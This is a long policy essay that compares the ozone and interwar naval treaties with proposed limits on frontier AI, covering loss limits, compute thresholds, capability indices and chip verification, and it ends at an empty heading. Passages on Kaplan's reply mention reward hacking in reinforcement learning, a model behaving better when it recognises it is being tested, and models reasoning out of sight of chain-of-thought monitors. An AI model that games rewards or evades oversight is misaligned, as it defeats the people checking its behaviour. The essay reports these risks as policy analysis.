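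Using 1986 as the common base year made the cuts harder for the Americans than for the Europeans. European companies were still selling CFCs for spray cans and could start by giving those up. The Americans had made most of that easy cut before 1986 and got no credit for it, so they had to cut CFCs in refrigeration, foam and other harder uses. The United States had once proposed a limit it already met, but the limit it eventually accepted required further reductions.

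Countries that stayed outside the treaty lost trade. Within a year of it taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and they were also to draw up a list of products containing CFCs that they would stop importing. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their consumption. If all 100 units exported in the example went to non-members, consumption would be 320 instead of 220. Members could exempt a non-member from the trade restrictions if it met the treaty's limits and reported its data.

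Developing countries saw the issue differently. An Indian diplomat told Benedick it was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The treaty let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person delay each cut by ten years, as long as they stayed below that level.

The Montreal Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, after at least 11 parties with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, so no country had to hold back while most of the others carried on. A week before the signing, the United States had proposed a rule that could have given a veto to any country producing at least 10% of the world's CFCs, including Japan and the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty*. Under the rule that countries adopted instead, holdouts could block the treaty only if they accounted for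 more than a third of world consumption.

Members had to report their production, imports and exports every year, but the treaty provided for no inspections and left penalties to be decided at a later meeting. The promise was believable mainly because there were few producers to watch and countries that stayed out lost trade. The voting rules also made the limits easier to tighten than to relax. Cancelling the 50% cut required the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and those supporters had to account for at least two-thirds of consumption. Deeper cuts required the same share of votes but only half of consumption, and they bound all members.

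Members used that power in 1990, when they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90, and later amendments, most recently the one agreed in Kigali, went further. Benedick told the Senate that by 2005 the ozone layer was slowly beginning to recover.

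### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had led the industry's opposition to new limits. In September 1986 it came out in favour of a worldwide limit, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. An environmental lawyer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* said a "late conversion" was better than none.

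DuPont said it had followed the science when it decided in 1988 to phase out production. In the mid-1970s it had promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious danger, and an executive later told Congress that nobody discussed money in the week of the decision. The dates support part of this account. On 4 March 1988, according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study, the company's chairman wrote to senators who wanted production to stop. At the time, DuPont held that the evidence didn't justify severe cuts. Less than two weeks later, an international panel reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont's managers decided on the phase-out within days.

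The change in 1986 is harder to explain that way. That September, DuPont said it still saw no immediate danger from current emissions. It did have a scientific reason to limit growth, because production was rising again and all the models predicted serious ozone loss if emissions rose to three to five times that level. But DuPont also wrote that neither the market nor regulation had given companies enough reason to introduce substitutes. It thought it could supply them in volume in about five years with the right incentives.

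Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, think those incentives mattered a great deal. The two most common CFCs had become barely profitable, while DuPont expected the substitutes, which few other companies could make, to sell for five to ten times as much. The refrigerant was such a small part of a refrigerator's price that buyers would hardly notice the increase. But no manufacturer would pay extra while ordinary CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes.

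According to Smith, DuPont's CFC patents expired in the 1940s. This rules out the suggestion some people have made that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents were running out, since the company changed its position in 1986.

The existence of substitutes can't explain the timing either. DuPont had identified several by 1980 but stopped funding the research because nobody would buy them. Its spending suggests that it had not made the secret breakthrough European producers suspected in 1986. Smith found that DuPont's research on substitutes didn't reach the company's normal level until 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts the spending at more than $30 million that year and $45 million the next.

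The threat of American regulation fits the timing better. In 1986 officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency were calling for an immediate 85% cut, and industry leaders expected strict national rules unless they acted first. By one estimate, American producers had lost 20% of the world market because of the 1978 ban, while European companies kept selling CFCs for spray cans. An international limit would bind DuPont's competitors too, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company's support depended on assurances that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

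Regulation probably explains why DuPont changed its position in 1986, and the new evidence explains why it went much further in 1988. The substitutes made both decisions affordable. Maxwell and Briscoe use the phrase "the green and the greedy" for this sort of alliance between environmentalists and companies that expect to profit.

DuPont didn't get everything it wanted. Congress taxed its windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and later restricted some of the substitutes. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of buying a new chemical.

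The quarrel over who should bear the burden also continued, with the sides reversed. DuPont and Atochem invested in both HCFCs, transitional chemicals that do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and HFCs, which contain no chlorine. Britain's ICI moved more decisively to HFCs. In the early 1990s most European governments wanted to phase out some HCFCs early, but France, the home of Atochem, did not. Governments were still promoting limits that suited their own companies, but by then every option being considered would have protected the ozone layer better than the 1987 treaty.

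### Why five navies accepted unequal fleets

On 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the great naval powers stop building battleships, scrap some they already had and accept a fixed ratio between their fleets. President Warren Harding meant to be patient at first, but he told Hughes that if the others refused, "we'll say 'God damn you, it's a race!'"

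The treaty, reprinted as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
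| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building one for ten years.

Britain gave up its claim to the largest navy because it could no longer afford to defend that claim. Its economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and its leaders feared that the United States would outbuild them, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The United States could have had the world's largest fleet only if Congress had kept paying for it, and both houses had just called for a disarmament conference.

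Japan's consent was the hardest to get. Its naval planners wanted 70% of American strength and the United States offered 60%. According to the U.S. Army, American code-breakers had read Tokyo's instructions and knew the lowest figure it would accept. In return for accepting 60%, Japan asked the United States and Britain not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. Hughes agreed, partly because he believed Congress wouldn't pay for stronger bases anyway.

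Japan could live with a smaller fleet because both countries planned for a battle in the Pacific, and an American fleet without forward bases would arrive weaker. If the American fleet started at 100 and the Japanese at 60, the two would meet as equals if the Americans lost 40% of their strength on the crossing. A critic quoted in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) dismissed the quarrel over ratios as "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real aim.

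Unequal shares are normal in arms control. In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) examined 29 agreements between rival states since 1918 and found that only seven changed the existing balance. He left out humanitarian agreements such as the landmine treaty. He argues that stronger states give up part of their lead only when they are short of resources and other conditions are right. His theory predicted the wrong outcome in six cases, so it describes only a tendency.

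The naval treaty had no inspectors. Governments told one another when they began and finished each replacement ship, and gave its tonnage and main dimensions. They had six months to make the condemned ships unfit for war, by removing the guns and either the armour or the engines, and another year to finish scrapping them. A government might understate a battleship's weight, but it could hardly hide the ship during the years it took to build. The treaty also required two years' notice before a government could leave.

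### How the competition moved to cruisers

For other warships, mainly cruisers, the treaty limited only the size and guns of each ship. A cruiser could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches, and a navy could build as many as it could pay for. France, Britain, Japan and the United States could therefore keep competing without breaking the treaty.

The concession on bases made large cruisers more attractive to the Americans, who now needed ships that could cross the Pacific without stopping at a fortified port. In 1925 the head of the US Navy recommended building cruisers of the maximum permitted size, according to Roger Dingman's history for the U.S. Naval Institute. Congress authorised eight but at first funded only two. Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers and limit their size. In the five years after the treaty, it started building nearly twice as much warship tonnage as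 the United States and Japan combined.

A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on limits for smaller warships. The Americans wanted to extend the battleship ratios to these ships, Britain wanted to keep its lead in cruiser numbers, and Japan wanted a better ratio than it had accepted in Washington. Each country again sought the limit that suited its own fleet.

They succeeded in London in 1930, after the stock-market crash made saving money more urgent. Japan got almost 70% of American strength in smaller warships overall, but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers. The Americans agreed to build their last heavy cruisers so slowly that Japan would have 72% of their heavy-cruiser strength in 1935, before its share fell. This let both governments claim success for a few years and postponed the argument to the next conference.

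### Why Japan left

The Japanese politicians who made the compromise suffered for it. Admiral Kanji Katō, the chief of the naval staff, had sworn in 1922 that "war with America starts today" and was determined to get 70%. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's support to overrule him. Soon after Hamaguchi won final approval for the treaty, a gunman shot him, and he later died of the wound. Katō's allies then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential navy posts.

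Japan now demanded equality with the United States and Britain. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and on 15 January 1936 its delegates walked out of the last conference in London. The limits expired at the end of that year.

Dingman blames the Japanese admirals but thinks the other two governments had also lost interest in naval limits. Each had another plan for its security. In the 1920s, cutting naval spending had seemed a way to restore prosperity, but by the mid-1930s governments had found that spending on warships could revive an economy. In 1922 Japan could treat the 60% ratio as a practical bargain because of what it got in return, but a decade later its navy saw it as a mark of inferior status.

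### Where AI is similar and where it isn't

Frontier AI resembles both cases in having few producers. The naval treaty needed only five governments, and the 20 or so main CFC producers outnumber today's frontier developers. However, the number of AI developers could grow quickly. Making CFCs or their substitutes required a chemical plant, and building a battleship required a shipyard. But anyone with enough chips can run or modify a published model, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to train a new one.

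AI is harder to monitor than ozone chemicals or battleships. Data centres are large and use a lot of power, so a government would have trouble hiding one, but the building looks the same whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Monitoring the Montreal Protocol required figures from factories and customs offices, while monitoring an AI agreement would require knowing what the chips were being used for.

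A larger difference between CFCs and AI is the availability of substitutes. People who bought CFCs wanted cold food or a working spray can, and another chemical could provide that. Some uses of AI are similar, because an older model may be good enough. But a developer that wants a stronger model than its rivals have can't substitute a weaker one. A company could still profit from a limit on AI, as DuPont did from the limits on CFCs. If the law required proof that a model was safe, the developers best at proving it would gain customers, which is one reason critics distrust Anthropic's proposals. DuPont's history suggests that a profit motive needn't undermine an agreement, provided that the limit reduces the danger and competitors can also meet it.

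Navies that couldn't build more battleships built more cruisers, the next most useful ship. There is a similar risk that a cap on pretraining would push developers to put more effort into later training.

Both cases also bear on the dispute with China. Montreal's trade ban and the American chip controls each withhold goods from outsiders. A country could escape the trade ban by meeting the same limits as everyone else, but the United States hasn't offered to lift the chip controls if China accepts limits on AI. Japan accepted a lower rank in 1922 because it got something it valued in return. Amodei's September plan gives China nothing comparable, so it is a worse offer than the one Japan later rejected as humiliating.

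The consumption formula would need changing to work for AI. A country no longer has the CFCs it exports, so the formula can subtract them. But a developer that sells access to a model still has the whole model for its own research, so subtracting sales would leave internal use out of the count. The formula would work better for computing power, because the developer's researchers can't use chip time while it is rented to a customer.

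The most important difference between these cases and AI is that using AI helps to make more of it. CFCs in a refrigerator didn't help DuPont invent a better refrigerant. If Japan had secretly built an extra battleship in 1925, the ship wouldn't have made its shipyards work any faster. But a secret AI model could speed up work on its successor.

That also shortens the time an agreement can go without revision. The naval powers planned to review their treaty for technical changes after eight years, and the members of the Montreal Protocol promised to review their limits at least every four years. Either interval would probably be too long for an agreement on AI.

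## Which measure of AI progress a limit uses, and whom it binds

AI developers could get round an agreement that limits something they can easily do without, as navies did by building cruisers when treaties limited battleships. Negotiators could limit the inputs to training, the measured capability of the finished model, the developer's internal use of it, or its release to customers. Each limit would restrain a different part of the work of a company or state that both builds and uses AI.

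| What the limit covers | Example | Effect on building | Effect on the developer's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | The draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per training run | Rules out the largest runs | None on models it already has |
| Measured capability | OpenAI's proposed limit on pretraining loss | Stops progress at an agreed level | None on models below that level |
| Internal use | Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slows work on the next model | Keeps the newest model out of some research |
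| Release | The restricted tiers for GPT-5.6 | Cuts revenue, but training can continue | None |

A capability limit also needs a rule for when models are tested. In November 2026, only Anthropic's own staff could use its strongest model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Jared Kaplan's essay of December 4, puts that model's score on Anthropic's in-house capability index at 186.3. Fable 5.2, the best model the company had released, scored 179.4. A limit that applied only at release would have let Anthropic keep using the stronger model for research.

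Developers sometimes limit internal use without any agreement, as OpenAI did in July when it paused use of a pre-release model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that tests before deployment had missed the failures that led to the pause.

### Why the amount of computation is a weak proxy

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP of training computation to identify frontier models. Training a model above this threshold triggers safety duties, but the laws don't forbid it. Computation is a convenient measure for lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

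The threshold works only if more computation reliably means more capability. In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were relying on this assumption just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. GPT-5 soon became an example. The research group Epoch AI estimated that it used less pretraining computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Following the earlier trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI was short of chips and had found ways to improve its models that took less computation.

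Kaplan's essay provides stronger evidence, reporting that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said some of the models below that threshold had advanced the frontier. A law that relied on the threshold alone could therefore miss some of the world's most capable models. Kaplan thought a developer might even stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run above 10^26 FLOP, though it would still need huge amounts of computing power for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

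Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. At the rate of algorithmic progress cited in the draft treaty, that tenfold reduction would help for about two years. The treaty's ceiling of 10^24 would probably still bind frontier developers today, but algorithmic progress would weaken it at the same rate. A limit on all the computing power a company uses for research, like the one in Gan's model, would last longer because experiments and reinforcement learning would count towards it.

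### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss is closer to capability because it measures what a training run has achieved. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, researchers give it text that it didn't see in training and note the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. They then take −log p, which is zero if the model was certain and right, and grows as the probability it gave to the right token shrinks. The loss is the average over all N tokens:

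loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

If a model assigns the correct token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 at three points in a text, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the loss, is 0.77. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, so the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A lower loss always means a lower perplexity, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

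OpenAI reports log-perplexity per token, another name for the loss. It measures this on a fixed snapshot of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on that code, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, these are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

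A lower loss usually means a better model, but not always a more accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model can score worse unless its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose each prediction is between two possible tokens. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.9 in nine predictions out of ten, and 0.001 in the tenth, has an average loss of 0.79. Another that gives the right token 0.6 in eight predictions and 0.4 in two has a lower average loss, 0.59, although its best guess is wrong twice as often.

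### Pachocki's proposal

On November 22, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki compared pretraining to building a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. In his simplified account, pretraining creates a model's latent abilities, and later training and prompting draw them out. GPT-4, at a loss of about 0.91, was OpenAI's first model that could reason productively in writing, which let the company train reasoning models. At losses below 0.8, transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared.

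If he's right, loss can serve as an early warning, because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when nobody yet knows everything the model will be able to do. It also stays useful after models have reached the top of ordinary benchmarks, regardless of how much of the research AI did.

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out. Further limits would follow. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

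OpenAI's loss curve suggests that developers have little time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, getting from there to 0.70 would take about two and a half months, and getting to 0.68 would take about four.

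That calculation assumes that the faster trend is real and will continue. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the curve's shape came partly from how OpenAI measured it, because the test text is code and newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted it had little test data. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, in The Free Press Journal, describes a footnote in which OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. Pachocki thought AI could rapidly produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

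He also listed weaknesses of his own measure. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses progress made after pretraining. It can't fall to zero, because no text is fully predictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach the minimum, smaller improvements in loss will mean larger gains in ability. Successive limits would therefore have to be closer and closer together, and developers would have to choose the spacing without knowing the minimum.

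### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's own models are an example. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

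| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that allowed no loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, presumably because they came from the same or very similar pretrained models, so no loss limit, however strict, could have allowed one and stopped the other. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on the company's own scale, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

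Pachocki's partial answer is that a limit on loss can restrict the models that later training builds on. By his account, a rule against any loss below 0.95 would have stopped GPT-4 and therefore the reasoning models that followed. But such a limit has to be set before the abilities it is meant to delay appear, and nobody knew in advance that a loss of 0.91 would make reasoning possible. Pachocki had also proposed combining loss with other measurements, so Kaplan's examples are a stronger objection to a limit on loss alone than to that combination.

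The second drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how training winds down, train for an additional objective, or use a format that doesn't match the test. The finished product could still be just as good for customers. Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

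Kaplan thinks a score like the ECI is harder to manipulate, because a company would have to weaken its product or lie about it. That is a good argument for models on sale, but a developer loses no customers by under-reporting an internal model. Capability scores also depend on how testers set a model up. Anthropic's comparison, for example, used the best internal settings for Claude and the public settings for OpenAI's models.

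Kaplan's third objection, about safety, is that a cap on pretraining would lead developers to put more reinforcement learning on top of smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to chase points instead of doing what people want. He compared four recent Claude models that went through later training together. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

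This is weak evidence that larger pretrained models are safer. All four models come from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of that. Kaplan acknowledged this possibility, as well as OpenAI's worry that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. He expected the models that monitor them to improve too.

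His alternative keeps loss as an early warning and adds several other measures:

- capability scores for finished models, such as the ECI
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- records of how much AI speeds up research and how far people remain involved
- embedded evaluators with access to unreleased models
- a wait before a new model helps to develop the next one

Only the wait directly limits anything by itself. The rest would need agreed thresholds, and Kaplan's plan, like Pachocki's, has no numbers for them.

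### What the ECI can and can't measure

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so a model that scores 60% on a hard one may be better than a model that scores 90% on an easy one. The ECI accounts for this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model needn't take every test to get a score, so the index can replace old benchmarks with harder ones.

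According to Epoch AI, the best public score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. Negotiators could write a speed limit in points per year, but the points come from a statistical model, and a 10-point gain may not add the same danger at every level. Epoch AI also warns that progress may have been slower on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Those tasks involve some of the abilities an agreement would most need to track, such as judging which experiment to run.

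Loss and the ECI also diverged in 2026. Loss fell much faster at OpenAI, but the company's ECI scores didn't rise correspondingly faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis METR published on December 5, that models differ in how well they use several tokens of output, a skill that a test of next-token prediction doesn't measure. Until someone confirms it, negotiators can't safely convert a limit on one measure into a limit on the other.

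### How much progress a loss limit would allow

Ivanov tried to estimate how fast models would keep improving if their loss stayed the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, whose pretrained versions were also public. He measured each one's loss on text published after all of them finished training, and adjusted for their different tokenizers (which split text into tokens). He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date.

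The part of the score that depends on the date, which is the progress that pretraining loss doesn't explain, rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. At these rates, a 10-point gain that would normally take nine months would take about 17 if loss were held fixed. Ivanov concluded that a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

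The formula fitted the data well, and the result was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. This is some evidence against Ord's worry about OpenAI's test. But Ivanov wasn't sure the estimate would hold for closed models, and he left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. None of the developers was working under a cap. Under one, companies would move people and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss would probably be faster than 52%.

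It could be much faster, judging by Kaplan's figures. The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months at an unchanged loss, or almost 16 points a year. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, and those months included Anthropic's move into reasoning models, which may have produced a one-off gain. Still, a loss limit in force then would hardly have slowed Anthropic.

### Which developers each measure would favour

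No developer has published how it would fare under a particular limit, so any answer has to be inferred from how developers train their models. A hard ceiling on the computation in each training run should favour the most efficient developer, which could build the strongest model below the ceiling. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. However, it has asked for a lower threshold for safety duties, not a ceiling, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most others because more Claude models would come under the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. This suggests that Anthropic isn't trying to shift the burden onto competitors, but the evidence is modest because Anthropic already does much of what the laws require.

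A loss limit would probably favour developers that are good at later training, and those that have fallen behind in pretraining. OpenAI was once in the first group. Mowshowitz noticed that its loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all its progress must have come from later training. But in 2026 its pretraining improved very quickly. A limit near 0.73 would now restrict what OpenAI has recently been best at, while a company with a loss of 0.82 could keep pretraining until it caught up. OpenAI may have other reasons to want such a limit, but its own curve is not evidence that the burden would fall mainly on rivals.

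An ECI limit would restrict whoever had the best finished model. On Anthropic's version of the index, its own Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The different settings could account for some of the gap, and Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's unreleased November model. Even so, a limit based on Kaplan's preferred measure would probably restrict his own company, Anthropic, at least as soon as OpenAI.

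A wait before internal use would most slow developers that rely heavily on AI in their research and often train a new best model. With a 14-day wait, a developer that trained six such models in a year would spend 84 days without its newest one, while a developer that trained two would spend 28. A company could reduce its total wait by making fewer, larger improvements, which would be counterproductive if the aim is to give people time to understand each step.

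Limits on training and limits on release would affect Chinese developers differently. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to learn from it, so the true gap might stay the same or grow. A limit on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. A government that cared most about staying ahead would therefore prefer release delays, which do the least to slow research inside American companies.

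### What a shared test would need

Developers can't yet agree on a common loss limit because their loss figures aren't comparable. OpenAI's test text is private, and developers use different tokenizers. A tokenizer that splits text into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to predict, which lowers the loss per token even if the model is no better.

Suppose two models read the same passage of 1,200 bytes, where a simple English letter takes up one byte. The first model's tokenizer splits the passage into 300 tokens, and the model has a loss of 0.8 per token. The second's splits it into 400, and the model has a loss of 0.6 per token. The total loss is 240 for both, even though the second model looks better per token. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens gives 0.2 for each, or about 0.29 in bits. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested that companies report bits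 per byte for this reason.

Microsoft has already made one direct comparison, in which its MAI-2 model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could do this because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Suleyman called this a special case and said the industry would need new test data.

A common test would need text that no developer had used in training. Ivanov could use recent web pages and code because his models were already finished. For a lasting agreement, someone would have to collect new text regularly and also score some older models on it, so that a change in the text wasn't mistaken for a change in ability. The text should cover several subjects, since a company that trains heavily on code would do unusually well on a test of code alone. The rules would also have to specify when in training to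 measure the loss, and how to score models that generate text without predicting one token at a time.

The text would also have to be kept secret from developers, who could otherwise train on it, or keep similar material out of training to make their loss look worse. An outsider would then have to run the test on unreleased models inside the company. Embedded evaluators could do this, but they would need to know that the model they were scoring was the one the company's researchers used.

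## Whether outsiders can check what developers do with their own models

A visitor to a large data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are doing. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run the agents that help a developer's own researchers. An outsider might want to confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model, or that an evaluator has tested the same model the researchers use. Both checks need records or equipment that also reveal how the developer works, so they depend heavily on how much a company or government will let others see.

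### Why states rarely let each other look

Arms races cost countries money they would rather spend on other things, yet governments seldom agree to stop them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), attribute this to the difficulty of inspection. Each country has to see enough of the other's forces to know that the other isn't cheating, but what it sees could also help it attack. In simplified form, an agreement is possible only if N ≤ L, where N is the least access that would reveal cheating and L is the most access that the inspected country can safely allow.

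Coe and Vaynman studied Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In Iraq, inspectors who could go anywhere would have learned how Saddam Hussein's government protected itself, which would have been useful to the United States. In the 1920s, foreign governments could monitor battleship construction without learning much else. Three cases can't show how often the security risk of inspection prevents an agreement. Rivals may also fail to agree because one of them expects to win the race.

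Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why some technologies are harder to limit than others. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely to tell them apart, which raises N. If the technology is embedded in much of the economy and the armed forces, close inspection reveals many unrelated secrets, which lowers L. In their data on modern weapons technologies, cooperation is hardest where both are true.

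Both are true of AI. An agreement that covers internal use makes inspection even harder, because the permitted and forbidden activities may involve the same model answering the same kind of question for different people. The best hope is a method that catches more violations while revealing less, and most technical proposals aim for that.

### Counting chips and confirming what they do

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that inspectors have to confirm both that a country is using its known chips as it declares and that it has no large hidden stock of others. The paper covers only work that takes thousands of AI chips for several months. It proposes six largely separate checks, three that use equipment and three that use people, so that one can make up for another's failure.

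*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating AI chips by tracking them from the factory. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start at once if governments let them in.

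A chip with the right security features could instead prove its location from a distance. A server in a known place sends it a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds can't be more than 300 km away. This is easier to accept than a visit because it reveals only a rough position. But it requires tamper-resistant chips, and it doesn't show what they are doing.

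A data centre could keep a register of every job its chips run, and inspectors could check the entries and add up the hours that nobody can account for. The draft agreement led by the United States and China sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for a run. A run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours if each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 in training. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to confirm just over 90% of its work to rule out such a run there in a single month. They would also have to add up the gaps from different months and sites, since an unexplained 4% a month at this site comes to more than 700,000 chip-hours within three months.

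Inspectors could check a developer's record of a computing job by rerunning part of the job and comparing the results. This would expose code and data, so Scher and Thiergart suggest doing it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. Governments would first have to build one. Baker and colleagues suggest that two kinds of device could limit the exposure, network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure things such as power use. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but both kinds still have unsolved technical problems.

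A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips. Training on many chips requires moving a lot of data between them, while answering a question in text sends out very little data. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a site could serve customers efficiently but would be nearly useless for a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the site but not to any code, and existing technology would need only minor changes.

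This method has a serious gap for an agreement between parties that both build and use AI. An AI agent that plans experiments for the next model produces text, just as a model serving customers does, so a site that can serve customers can also run a developer's automated researchers. Reinforcement learning further blurs the line between training a model and running one, because much of it consists of a model generating answers to be scored. Scher and Thiergart wrote mainly about pretraining, but they expected that agreements might later have to cover the running of finished models. They thought this would be difficult, because inspectors would have to know about every copy in use. They saw promise in keeping a model's parameters inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely.

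### Hardware that reports or enforces a rule

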